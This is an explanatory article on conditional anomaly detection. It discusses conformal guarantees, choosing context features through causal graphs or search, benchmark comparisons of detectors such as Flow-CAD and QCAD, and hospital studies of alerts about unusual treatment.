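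The impossibility result does not apply to a context with positive probability, such as "icy" in a log with three surfaces. It also holds only if we assume nothing about the data. If behaviour changes smoothly with grip, moments with similar grip carry information about a grip of 4.137.

### Guarantees for groups, and their price

If the analyst chooses the categories in advance, Vovk's method guarantees a false alarm rate at or below the target in each one, because it compares each new case only with calibration cases from the same category. An alarm at the 1% level requires at least 99 calibration cases in the category. If half the driving log goes to calibration, ice has about 250 cases and the smallest possible p-value is 0.4%. Even if both flooded moments went to calibration, the smallest p-value for a flood would be 1/3, so no car on a flooded road could trigger an alarm at any sensible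 level. Without a familiarity check, the lack of alarms would look like normal driving.

Separate calibration requires groups that don't overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction, so one set of thresholds can cover icy roads, night driving and new drivers together. In the version of their method that uses no randomisation, the false alarm rate in a group never exceeds the target but can fall below it by up to

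number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases)

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, the false alarm rate on ice can fall at most 4 percentage points below the target. A 5% target therefore guarantees a rate between 1% and 5%, but with a 1% target the detector might almost never raise an alarm on ice. For floods the formula gives 1,000 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the shortfall.

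Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases with similar contexts. In *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a setting called the bandwidth to control how similar a case must be to count. With a very wide bandwidth, every case counts equally and the test is the ordinary one. With a bandwidth close to zero, the p-value becomes a random number between 0 and 1, so the test still flags 1% of normal cases, but at random. Between these extremes, narrowing the bandwidth makes the test more specific to the context but bases it on fewer cases. Wu and colleagues also guarantee a limit on the average share of alarms that are false, provided that the mix of contexts is the same in calibration and in use.

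If the mix of contexts changes by a known amount, weights can correct for it. *ConfHit* (2026) uses a formula from earlier work by Jin and Candès that weights each case by how much more or less common its context has become. Suppose floods rise from 0.02% of moments to 20%, and the whole driving log serves as the calibration set. Each flooded moment gets a weight of 1,000 and every other moment a weight of 0.8, so the total, including the new moment, is 11,000. If the new moment is flooded, its own weight is 1,000, so its p-value can't fall below about 9%. Weighting restores the average guarantee, but it adds no evidence about driving in floods.

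At the rate of flooding in the log, collecting 99 flooded moments would take about 495,000 moments in all. Assuming a shape for the distribution can reduce the number needed. If speeds follow a bell curve, a 1% test based on 99 earlier cases flags any speed more than 2.6 sample standard deviations from their average. With five earlier cases the threshold is 5.0 standard deviations, and with two it is 78. If the two flooded moments had speeds of 20 and 22 mph, the test would not flag any car travelling at less than 131 mph.

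## Which features should count as context?

With ten features, any one can be the feature we judge, and its context can be any subset of the other nine. This includes the empty subset, which means judging the feature by itself. That makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 pairs of a judged feature and a context. Twenty features give more than 10 million.

Testing every pair would produce too many false alarms for an analyst to handle. If each of the 5,120 tests has a false alarm rate of 1%, a normal record raises 51 false alarms on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 1% by 5,120, which lowers the rate for each test to about 2 in a million. With bell-shaped residuals, the threshold then rises from 2.6 to 4.8 standard deviations, so a car going 4 standard deviations faster than expected on ice would not be flagged.

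In *Mining Multidimensional Contextual Outliers from Categorical Relational Data*, Tang, Pei and colleagues (2013) ran a broad search of this kind on tables of categories. Their program looks for a small group and a much larger one that share some values and differ in others, then reports the small group as an outlier relative to the larger one. Even a table of 958 tic-tac-toe boards with nine columns contained 42,711 distinct groups. In a table of 160 people, the program reported divorced college graduates as outliers because there were 2 of them, against 16 divorced people with a junior-high education. That ratio of 8 exceeded the cut-off of 5, while the ratio in the whole table, 59 people with a junior-high education to 13 college graduates, did not. But if divorce were unrelated to education, 18 people drawn at random from those two education groups would still include at most 2 college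 graduates about 30% of the time.

The choice of context features has to be narrowed before testing starts. People who know the subject can pick the features, an analyst can derive them from a causal diagram, or a program can search the data for them.

### Knowledge of the subject

Song and colleagues' rule was to treat a feature as context if no user would take its values alone as a sign of trouble. For a car, such features might be the road surface, the street and the time of day. Liang and Parthasarathy cite six earlier works as evidence that separating context from behaviour makes detection more precise.

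Sometimes the context isn't a column in the data and has to be estimated. Wilkinghoff and colleagues describe a camera that sees one person in a museum gallery. At night, a staff member on patrol is normal but a stranger is not. During opening hours, a visitor kneeling is normal, but a staff member kneeling is suspicious. The time and the opening hours are easy to look up, but the system has to estimate from the picture who the person is, and then work out whether that person is allowed to be there.

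Subject knowledge may also be a reason to give one feature two roles, as with heat use in the heating example. Two detectors with different contexts can catch both summer waste and broken valves, and this adds one test rather than thousands.

A harder problem is that Song and colleagues' rule can allow a feature that the fault has changed. No gear is alarming in itself, so the rule would allow gear as context for a car's speed. But an automatic gearbox chooses the gear largely from the speed. If a car is doing 70 mph on ice in top gear, its speed is normal for that gear, so a detector that used only gear as context would miss the danger.

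### Judging an effect given its causes

In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues propose judging each feature given its direct causes, which excludes the gear from the context. They assume the analyst has a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The score is the negative logarithm of the tail probability given the feature's direct causes. They write that whether a value is likely given its effects is "irrelevant for root cause analysis".

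For ten features, this rule leaves ten tests instead of 5,120. If the graph is right, the ten scores are also statistically independent. Each test then needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, or a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations, to keep the overall rate at 1%.

A river shows why the direction matters. Suppose the flow at an upstream station has a standard deviation of 1 around its average. The flow downstream is the upstream flow plus water that joins in between, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives two floods, with each score in standard deviations from what we would expect:

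| Flood | Upstream flow alone | Downstream given upstream | Upstream given downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm upstream: both flows 4 above average | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Storm between the stations: only the downstream flow 4 above average | 0.0 | 4.0 | −2.8 |

Judging each station given the water that flows into it locates both storms. Judging the upstream station given the downstream one understates the upstream storm and flags a normal upstream flow as anomalous during the other storm.

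Looking for the most extreme reading doesn't locate the source either. If the upstream flow is 2 above average and the joining water is 1 above, the downstream flow is 3 above. That is 2.1 standard deviations for the downstream station, compared with 2 for the upstream one. The downstream station therefore looks slightly more extreme, although the unusual flow began upstream. The gap can be much larger when an effect isn't proportional to its cause. If the effect is the cube of a normally distributed cause, a cause 3 standard deviations above average produces an effect about 7 standard deviations above average. The two values are equally rare, which is why the score uses tail probabilities.

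Janzing and colleagues tried the rule on three English rivers, the Hodder, the Calder and the Ribble, which meet just above a measuring station. They used 3,267 daily readings to fit a linear regression that predicts the flow at that station from the flows at three stations upstream, and then scored the first 90 usable days of 2019. On 16 March the station had its largest flow. By itself this flow was 9.58 standard deviations from the average, but given the upstream flows it was 2.39, just below their threshold of 2.5.

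Three days earlier, all four stations had very high conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues suggest heavy rain that morning as a possible explanation. Their graph did not include rain, so a single storm would have shown up as four separate faults.

### Conditioning on a consequence of the fault

Suppose the car also records whether its wheels are slipping. In the driving log's 500 icy moments, say the wheels slip in both of the fast ones and in 2 of the 498 slow ones. Given ice alone, the frequency of fast driving is 0.4%, a surprise of 8 bits. Given ice and slipping wheels, it is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the surprise falls to 1 bit. The detector now treats the fast car as normal because the context includes wheel slip, which the speed caused.

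More data would make this worse. A log 100 times as long would have 400 moments of slipping on ice, enough for the detector to assign the 50% with high confidence. With the short log, a check for unfamiliar contexts might at least flag slipping on ice as rare, though it would not identify the speed as the problem.

The more closely a consequence follows the fault, the better it hides the fault. In the river example, let σ be the standard deviation of the water that joins between the stations. If the upstream flow is 4 standard deviations above average and the joining water is average, the score of the upstream flow given the downstream flow is

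4σ / √(1 + σ²)

With σ = 1 this is 2.8, as in the table. With σ = 0.25 it is about 1, so a very rare flood upstream looks ordinary.

Methods that predict every feature from all the others run this risk with every feature that has effects in the data. The causal rule avoids it by judging the slip given the speed and the surface, and the speed given the surface. Slipping is expected when a car drives fast on ice, so the slip gets a low score, while the speed gets a high one because it is unusual on ice.

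### Testing the causal graph

The causal rule depends on an accurate graph, and analysts rarely know the true graph. A high conditional score can mean that something went wrong at that feature or that the graph has its causes wrong, and an analyst can't tell which from the score alone.

Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, turn this ambiguity into a test of the graph. Suppose engineers know which component started an incident. If the graph is right, every other feature should look normal given its causes. With L other features, and S the largest of their conditional scores in natural logarithms, the p-value is

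p = 1 − (1 − e^(−S))^L

If the largest of ten scores is 9, p is about 0.001, so one incident is enough to reject the graph. The test can use an upper limit on the number of root causes instead of exact knowledge of them. It is biased towards rejection if the engineers picked the incident because it looked anomalous.

The test catches only mistakes in the graph that raise the scores, such as leaving out the arrow between a river and the station it flooded. It also requires an estimate of each feature's distribution given its causes, which is hard to get when there are many causes.

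Orchard and colleagues therefore offer a version of the test that scores each feature only by how unusual it is by itself. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. In the form that Ebtekar and colleagues give, if we draw a cause at random from those that score at least 5 bits, the probability that its effect scores 15 bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024. A large jump in score from cause to effect is evidence that the graph is missing something. The principle can fail for a particular value of the cause, because a mechanism may turn one narrow band of ordinary values into extreme results. This version also requires a graph in which at most one path connects any two features.

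### Searching with an expert's help

When nobody can name the context or draw the graph, a program can try many contexts and learn which ones work. WisCon, the method in *Wisdom of the Contexts*, starts from every way of splitting the features into context and behaviour. Ten features give 1,022 splits. For each split, WisCon groups records with similar contexts and scores the behaviour within each group using an isolation forest, which cuts the data at random and gives high scores to records that take few cuts to separate from the rest. It then rescales the scores from 0 to 1 and counts 0.9 or more as an alarm.

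An expert then labels a small number of records as normal or anomalous. If ε is the weighted share of these labels that a context gets wrong, the context's importance is

½ ln((1 − ε) / ε)

A context with an error of 10% gets an importance of 1.10, and one with an error of 40% gets 0.20. Contexts that are wrong more than half the time get a negative importance, and the program drops them. The final anomaly score is the average over the remaining contexts, weighted by importance.

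Most contexts miss any given anomaly, so the program has to choose carefully which records to show the expert. It usually picks records that close to half of the contexts flag, weighted by importance. When the expert labels a record normal, the program gives that label a weight of zero. A context therefore loses importance for missing anomalies but not for raising false alarms, which are limited only by the 0.9 threshold.

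On a synthetic table of 25,250 records with 250 conditional anomalies, WisCon's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.82 with 20 labels and 0.88 with 100. The same kind of forest reached 0.81 using only the true context, so the labels mostly made up for not knowing the context. The benefit was clearer on a table whose anomalies came from three different contexts, where WisCon reached 0.72 with 100 labels and the best single-context detector reached 0.61.

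ConOut also builds its own contexts, but it takes each record's highest score over all of them. It scored only 0.16 on the first table. The WisCon study attributes this mainly to ConOut's choice of contexts, which were very different from the true one. It adds that, given enough contexts, a normal record is likely to look anomalous in one of them.

Labels are sometimes more useful for training an ordinary classifier than for choosing contexts. On a data set of handwritten digits, a random forest with 100 labels scored 1.0, while WisCon scored 0.62. WisCon also can't try every split when there are many features. With 15 or more, it first compresses them into ten weighted combinations, so its contexts no longer correspond to anything as simple as the road surface.

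### Searching without labels

King chooses a single context feature using normal records alone. The detector is a conditional Wasserstein autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the record from that list. Records that it rebuilds badly get high anomaly scores. The network receives the context feature both when compressing and when rebuilding, and it has to rebuild only the other features. ("Wasserstein" refers to the way training keeps the compressed records close to a standard distribution.)

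The program tries each candidate feature as the context by training the network for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. It also trains a version without context, then keeps the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of normal records. One epoch takes about 4% as long as full training, so trying all 38 features of a census table takes roughly 18 minutes.

A network with a context feature has one less feature to rebuild, which would make its loss misleadingly low. The program corrects for this by adding the surprise of the context value, estimated from how often that value occurs. As in the driving log, the loss and this surprise add up to the surprise of the whole record, which is the same whichever feature is the context. If the networks modelled the data perfectly, every candidate context would score the same. The search therefore finds the context that helps this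 particular network learn quickly, which may not be the one in which anomalies stand out.

King compared the method with the same network without context on eight data sets. The last column gives the best result from any single context feature, which King found using the test labels.

| Data set | AUROC without context | AUROC with chosen context | Chosen context | AUROC with best context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
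| bank | 0.654 | 0.687 | loan | 0.695 |
| beth | 0.996 | 0.996 | none | 0.997 |
| census | 0.676 | 0.743 | occupation | 0.743 |
| cmc | 0.702 | 0.751 | husband's education | 0.787 |
| kdd | 0.674 | 0.639 | guest login | 0.872 |
| lanl | 0.999 | 0.999 | login ID | 1.000 |
| sf | 0.678 | 0.895 | number of C-class solar flares | 0.906 |
| spotify | 0.697 | 0.665 | loudness | 0.711 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.797 | | 0.839 |

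The chosen context helped on four data sets, made no difference on two and worsened results on kdd and spotify. Most of the average gain comes from sf, a table of 1,066 solar flare records, 43 of which are anomalies. Excluding sf, the averages would be 0.783 with context and 0.771 without. All the results come from one random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The kdd data describe network connections. There the search picked whether the user had logged in as a guest, when conditioning on the network service would have raised the AUROC to 0.872. (Elsewhere the paper lists kdd with no context chosen and an AUROC of 0.674, which would make the average 0.801.)

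The 0.839 in the last column overstates what a better search could achieve. Even if context made no difference, the best of ten candidate features would beat the result without context by about 0.03 on average, assuming their results varied around it by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02.

### Treating all features alike

Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that a detector has to infer what is normal from the context. A fast heartbeat is normal during exercise but may be an emergency at rest, so they would use a movement sensor as context for the heart rate.

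They also reject the usual alternative of merging all the sensors into one representation and looking for anything unusual. Such a model learns to predict or reconstruct its inputs, and that goal doesn't keep the movement sensor and the heart rate in separate roles. They respond to the complaint that modelling context adds complexity by arguing that systems without it need people to readjust thresholds or retrain models whenever conditions change. They concede that some anomalies break physical or safety limits in every context, and that a simpler model may be preferable for those.

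Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiments. It also doesn't settle which features are the context, because its general formula lets any subset of the sensors serve as context for the rest. That choice still has to be based on knowledge of the subject, causal relationships or a search.

Treating all features alike avoids that choice, and it can work well. *AD-MERCS* (2023), a paper on a detector of the same name, includes a test on 30 simple patterns with two features each. The anomalies were obvious in a plot but invisible in either feature by itself. The best detector was a nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't distinguish context from behaviour. It can find an odd combination of two ordinary values because that combination is far from other records. A detector that treated each feature separately came last.

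The WisCon study has a similar comparison on five larger tables with artificial conditional anomalies. LOF is a detector that treats all features alike and compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. ROCOD, the regression blended with neighbours, received the true context. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Table | Features | LOF, all features alike | ROCOD, true context |
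|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one context | 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic, three contexts | 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, one context | 50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Ocean and weather readings | 11 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| House prices | 9 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Knowing the context made little difference on three of the tables but a large difference on house prices. Price is the only behaviour feature of the nine in the house table, so eight ordinary features dilute an odd price. In the ten-feature synthetic tables, three to five features can be odd at once, which puts an anomalous record much further from its neighbours.

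But dividing the features correctly was not enough. LOF reached only 0.17 when the researchers grouped the houses by their context features and ran it on the prices within each group. A group of broadly similar houses still contains a wide range of normal prices, whereas ROCOD predicts a price for each house.

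## How well do the detectors work when they are tested?

Measuring how often a detector is right requires knowing which records are anomalous, and real tables seldom include that information. Researchers either plant anomalies in ordinary data and count how many a detector finds, or run it on real records and ask experts to judge the alarms. Planting allows exact comparisons, but the results depend on how the researchers made the anomalies. Expert review uses real cases but covers only the ones the experts are shown.

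### Twenty tables with planted anomalies

Li and colleagues compared Flow-CAD with 13 other detectors on 20 tables of 159 to 20,000 rows, on subjects such as abalones, forest fires and power plants. The tables were released with QCAD, the percentile method, which has the same first author as Flow-CAD. Each table came already divided into context and behaviour, so the comparison does not test anyone's ability to choose the context.

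Li and colleagues first rescaled the numerical columns to run from 0 to 1. They then randomly picked between 0.8% and 10% of the rows in each table. In those rows, they added or subtracted a random amount between 0.1 and 0.5 in every behaviour column and left the context unchanged. They repeated this with seven random seeds, which gave 140 tables. Flow-CAD trained on the same rows it then scored, including the anomalies.

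The table below gives each detector's average rank among the 14, where 1 is best, and its average area under the precision-recall curve. Anomalies make up 5.6% of the average dataset, so a random ordering would score about 0.06 in the last column.

| Detector | Uses context | Rank, precision-recall | Rank, AUROC | Mean precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-CAD | yes | 1.90 | 2.05 | 0.84 |
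| QCAD | yes | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues' method | yes | 4.10 | 4.80 | 0.69 |
| ROCOD | yes | 5.55 | 6.25 | 0.52 |
| HBOS | no | 6.35 | 6.25 | 0.40 |
| LUNAR | no | 6.60 | 5.80 | 0.42 |
| LoPAD | partly | 11.90 | 12.25 | 0.10 |

HBOS and LUNAR were the best of the nine detectors that don't use context. HBOS draws a histogram of each column and gives a high score to rows whose values fall in the short bars. LUNAR is a neural network that scores a row by how it relates to its nearest neighbours.

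Flow-CAD's average lead over QCAD is small. It had the larger precision-recall area on 13 of the 20 tables, but each method had the higher AUROC on 10. The differences on some tables were large. Flow-CAD was ahead by about 0.2 on tables about body fat and a power plant, and QCAD was ahead by about as much on tables about aerofoil noise and machine maintenance. When Li and colleagues left out one table at a time, Flow-CAD always ranked first on the precision-recall measure, but it fell to second on AUROC in 4 of the 20 cases. These results give an analyst little reason to expect either method to beat the other on a new table.

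QCAD and Flow-CAD differ more clearly in speed. QCAD builds a new reference group for every row, whereas Flow-CAD trains one network and reuses it. On the largest table, 20,000 rows of ocean readings, QCAD took 595 seconds of processor time and Flow-CAD took 69, including training. QCAD was still faster overall on 4 of the 20 tables, because Flow-CAD has to train before it can score any rows.

Song and colleagues' method came third, but the test used a modified version of it. This version fits a single five-component mixture to all the columns together and computes the conditional density from that, instead of linking two mixtures as the original does. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original would have done.

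LoPAD's result is suspiciously poor. It has no fixed context, because it predicts each column from a few others. On half of the tables its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank planted anomalies as more normal than untouched rows. On a table of heart failure patients its AUROC was 0.11, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.89. Something in how this version of LoPAD handles these anomalies must lower their scores, so this test is weak evidence against predicting every column from others.

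### How many of the anomalies need context?

HBOS scores one column at a time, so it can't detect a conditional anomaly whose values are each ordinary on their own. It still ranked first on four tables (forest fires, heart failure, hepatitis and liver disease), with areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.98 and 1.00. The anomalies planted in those tables must therefore be visible in single columns.

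The way Li and colleagues planted the anomalies explains why. If the values of a column are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an upward shift of 0.3 pushes any value above 0.7 out of range, and a downward shift of 0.3 does the same to any value below 0.3. The average shift is 0.3, so about 30% of the shifted values end up out of range unless they are clipped, and Li and colleagues don't mention clipping. With one behaviour column, a check for out-of-range values would catch 30% of the anomalies. With five independent columns it would catch 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and with ten it would catch 97%. It would raise no false alarms, because no normal row has values outside the range.

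Skewed columns make shifted values even easier to detect. If one patient has an extremely high level of a liver enzyme, rescaling squeezes almost everyone else into the bottom tenth of the range. Any downward shift for one of those other patients then produces a negative number, and any upward shift moves them into a nearly empty region.

Grouping the 20 tables by their number of behaviour columns shows the effect in the published scores. These are average precision-recall areas:

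| Behaviour columns | Tables | Flow-CAD | QCAD | Song and colleagues' method | ROCOD | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 10 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the benchmark that context helps. With up to three behaviour columns, HBOS finds few of the anomalies and the conditional methods find most of them. With five or more, HBOS beats ROCOD, which uses the context, and comes fairly close to the other conditional methods. A high score on those seven tables shows that a detector can spot large errors in many columns at once, which is different from detecting a value that is unusual for its context, such as a car's speed on an icy road.

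The test design also favours detectors that add up evidence from all the behaviour columns. When Li and colleagues changed Flow-CAD to use only the worst column of each row, its average precision-recall area fell from 0.84 to 0.71. When they instead removed the cap on each column's contribution, the area on the heart failure table fell from 0.97 to 0.74. As with the results for QCAD's cap, the anomalies in these tests were wrong in every behaviour column, so the results may not hold when a single sensor fails.

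The benchmark counts all the untouched rows as normal, but they are real measurements and some may be anomalies. A detector loses points if it ranks one of these anomalies at the top of its list.

### A mismatch across three columns

Independent shifts don't test whether a detector can notice an odd combination of ordinary behaviours, such as the plant's pressure and temperature. Li and colleagues built a separate data set for this. Each row has three behaviour columns and one of two contexts. The context determines only whether an even or odd number of the three values is negative. Any one or two of the columns look exactly the same in both contexts.

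The detector was trained on 800 rows, 5% of which had the wrong context. It then scored 800 new rows under both the right and the wrong context, and its accuracy was the share of rows where the wrong context got the higher anomaly score. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Flow-CAD | 100% |
| Network that predicts the average behaviour | 46% |
| A separate flow model for each column | 50% |
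| Flow-CAD with the context blanked out | 50% |

A network that predicts averages fails because every column has the same average in both contexts. A method that adds up separate scores for each column can't get more than 75% right, however much it is trained. Suppose four rows have the same positive first value and differ only in the signs of the other two values, which are ++, −−, +− and −+. The first two rows belong to the even context and the last two to the odd one. Within each context, the second and third columns are each positive in one row and negative in the other. For each row, subtract the score under the correct context from the score under the wrong one. Because the column scores are added, the four differences must sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. A row earns a point if its difference is positive and half a point if it is zero, so the four rows can earn at most three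 points.

That limit applies to QCAD and ROCOD, which both score each column separately, although Li and colleagues didn't run either on this test. The proof doesn't cover Flow-CAD, which also adds up column scores, because its network receives all three values when it predicts each one. Few real faults depend on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. The test shows that the method can learn such a pattern from 800 rows, but it doesn't measure how often such patterns occur in practice.

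Anomalies are common in these benchmarks, which also makes every detector look better than it would where anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 1% of normal rows. If 5.6% of rows are anomalies, as in the average table here, 84% of its alarms are correct. If one row in 1,000 is an anomaly, only 8% of its alarms are correct, and in a hospital someone has to read the 92% that are false.

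### Unexpected treatment

Hospitals already use software that warns doctors about possible mistakes. Most of it relies on rules written by experts, such as lists of drugs that shouldn't be combined. These rules are expensive to write and cover only the mistakes the experts thought of. A group at the University of Pittsburgh tried conditional anomaly detection instead. The project's web page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, explains that an ordinary detector would pick out patients with rare diseases, whereas the group wanted to find treatment that is unusual for the patient's condition. The patient's state is the context, and the doctor's decision is the behaviour.

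Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, describe the method and a test on 4,486 patients who had had heart surgery. They divide each patient's record at 8 a.m. each day and turn everything up to that point into 9,282 features, such as the last platelet count, how fast it is falling and how long ago the patient first received a drug. They record the decisions in the next 24 hours as yes-or-no values, one for each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 medications.

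A separate model for each decision estimates how probable it is given the patient's state. It uses a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates the mornings followed by a "yes" from those followed by a "no", and converts a patient's position relative to that boundary into a probability. Using thousands of features would make the estimates unreliable, so each model draws on at most 15 groups of them, where a group might be everything known about the platelet count. The anomaly score of a decision is

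1 − P(decision | patient's state)

Suppose similar patients receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, 95% of the time, and this patient doesn't. The probability of that omission is 0.05, so its score is 0.95. The next morning, the program rescores the omission using the updated record, and the alert score is the lower of the two. If new test results have reduced the expected rate of heparin to 60%, the second score is 0.60, and so is the alert score. This prevents alerts about decisions that were surprising at first but make sense given the updated record.

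### What the doctors thought of the alerts

Hauskrecht and colleagues trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. They discarded about 40% of the models, keeping only those that predicted decisions moderately well, with an AUROC of at least 0.68. From 4,870 candidate alerts, they chose 222 for 100 patients. These alerts concerned tests that nobody had ordered, drugs that the patient wasn't getting, or drugs that the patient was still getting. Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, judged whether each alert was useful, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three thought so.

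The doctors found 121 of the 222 alerts useful, or 55%, and would have acted on 51%. Usefulness rose with the alert score, from 25% in the lowest band to 66 of 99 alerts, or two thirds, in the highest. Part of this rise has another explanation. Most of the strongest alerts were about missing laboratory tests, which the doctors endorsed more often than the other kinds at any strength. Subtracting the published counts for strong alerts from the totals makes it possible to compare like with like:

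| Kind of alert | Score 0.8 or higher | Score below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Test not ordered | 51 of 70 useful (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Drug continued | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| Drug not given | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |

Stronger alerts were more often useful in all three rows, though for the two kinds of drug alert the numbers are too small to be sure. A randomly chosen useful alert has a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one 64% of the time, so the score gives some information about whether a decision was a mistake, but not much.

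Hauskrecht and colleagues deliberately chose more alerts with high scores, and preferred patients with several alerts to save the doctors reading time. An alert picked at random from the 4,870 candidates would probably have been useful less than 55% of the time. The doctors also judged only alerts, so the study can't show how many mistakes the method missed, or how often the doctors would have wanted a reminder about a decision that the models classified as normal.

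The doctors also disagreed about which alerts were useful. Two doctors in the same group gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of the alerts, depending on the pair. Some of the gap between 55% and 100% therefore comes from disagreement among experts, so no detector could close it completely.

Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their result with existing drug-safety alerts, which doctors dismiss 49% to 96% of the time. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because doctors on a busy ward also dismiss correct alerts when they are tired of them or in a hurry, whereas the fifteen reviewers were reading old cases with no patient waiting.

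### Why the false alerts were false

One of the correct alerts concerned a patient who had been taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before the operation. The hospital ordered it for one week, the patient stayed longer, and nobody renewed the order. Neither the patient nor the lack of levothyroxine was unusual alone, so the mistake showed only when the two were considered together.

The false alerts mostly came from something that the models left out:

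- A patient two days out of surgery would normally get heparin, and the program recommended it. But the patient was bleeding and about to have another operation. A doctor had written this in the progress notes, which the program didn't read.
- A patient with a new heart valve was changing from heparin to warfarin, another drug against clots. A blood test showed a strong effect, and the program recommended stopping the warfarin. The level was acceptable for someone with a mechanical valve.
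- Doctors sometimes replace one drug with another that does the same job. Each model covers a single decision, so it reports the first drug as missing even though the patient is taking the substitute.

In the first two cases, the context features don't fully describe the patient's situation, so a decision that was unlikely given the program's records was likely given what the doctor knew. Better data would help, as Hauskrecht and colleagues expect. The third case is the same problem the plant had with pressure and temperature, and a model of all the drug orders together could avoid it.

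Even with a complete record, some unusual decisions would still be right. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010) studied drugs that intensive care patients were expected to get but didn't. In *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, they point out that unusual treatment "may be intended and justified". A doctor who departs from custom for a good reason will still trigger an alert.

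### Intensive care and prescriptions

*Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, by the same group (Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues), repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 24,658 intensive care stays. It limits the number of alerts for each decision in proportion to how common the decision is. If doctors order aspirin on 40% of patient-days and the multiplier is 0.05, the program may raise an aspirin alert on at most 2% of patient-days. Without such a limit, rarely used drugs could trigger too many alerts, because leaving them out is nearly always correct.

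Sixteen doctors judged 400 alerts about omissions and found 52% of them true, including 66% of those about laboratory tests and 44% of those about drugs. A later review by 18 clinicians of 240 alerts from the same set of admissions gave rates between 44% and 71%. Hauskrecht and colleagues estimate that the program would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A 20-bed unit would get 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them useful.

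That estimate covers only the decisions the models could predict well. Of 1,075 medication models, 156 passed the quality test, compared with 99 of 222 models for laboratory tests. For the other drugs, the program would raise no alerts, and a nurse or doctor might take the lack of an alert as approval.

MedAware, a commercial product, applies the idea to prescriptions by flagging a drug or dose that is very improbable given the patient's characteristics. Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018), in *Better medicine through machine learning*, report a review by Gordon Schiff and colleagues, who checked its alerts against patients' charts. Three quarters of the alerts were valid, and three quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful. So about 56% of all alerts were both valid and useful, very close to the rates in the Pittsburgh studies. In another analysis of 10,668 MedAware alerts, the hospital's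 existing software would not have raised 68% of them, so the method adds to the rules that experts write.

Evidence from live use is scarcer, but it matters more because an alert does no good if the doctor ignores it. A 600-bed hospital with no earlier decision-support software tried an alerting system on real orders as they came in. The system raised 399 alerts, on 1.6% of orders. Reviewers considered 72% of the alerts clinically relevant, and 41% led the prescriber to change or cancel the order.

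Across these studies, between four and seven in ten alerts were worth a doctor's attention. That rate justifies showing alerts to someone who can check the patient, but it is far too low for software to change a treatment by itself.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

All these detectors learn what is normal from what doctors did, which may differ from what they should have done. Saria and colleagues give the example of a model trained on past decisions to admit patients to hospital. Those decisions depended partly on whether a bed was free and what insurance the patient had, so the model could wrongly classify a sick patient as not needing admission. A conditional detector trained on the same records would treat sending that patient home as normal.

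The detector misses common errors. Suppose 90% of doctors in the records fail to give a drug that a certain kind of patient needs. Omitting the drug then gets an anomaly score of 0.1 and raises no alert, while prescribing it gets a score of 0.9. Hauskrecht and colleagues count it as an advantage that the models can be updated continually to follow current practice. But if a bad habit spread through the hospital, updating would also lower its anomaly score, and the alerts about it would stop.

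## Why can a designed reward fail on a combination nobody anticipated?

A designer who checks a reward one condition at a time can find it right in every test, and it can still be badly wrong when two of those conditions occur together. Stopping distance is a simple example. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops after

d = v² / (2μg)

metres, where v is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road. With μ at 0.7 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, the distances are:

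| Speed | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 35 m |
| 90 km/h | 46 m | 319 m |

Going from 30 to 90 km/h on a dry road adds 40.5 m to the braking distance, and ice adds 30.3 m at 30 km/h. Adding both to the original 5.1 m predicts 76 m for 90 km/h on ice. The actual distance is 319 m because the effects multiply. Tripling the speed makes the distance nine times as long and ice makes it seven times as long, so together they make it 63 times as long.

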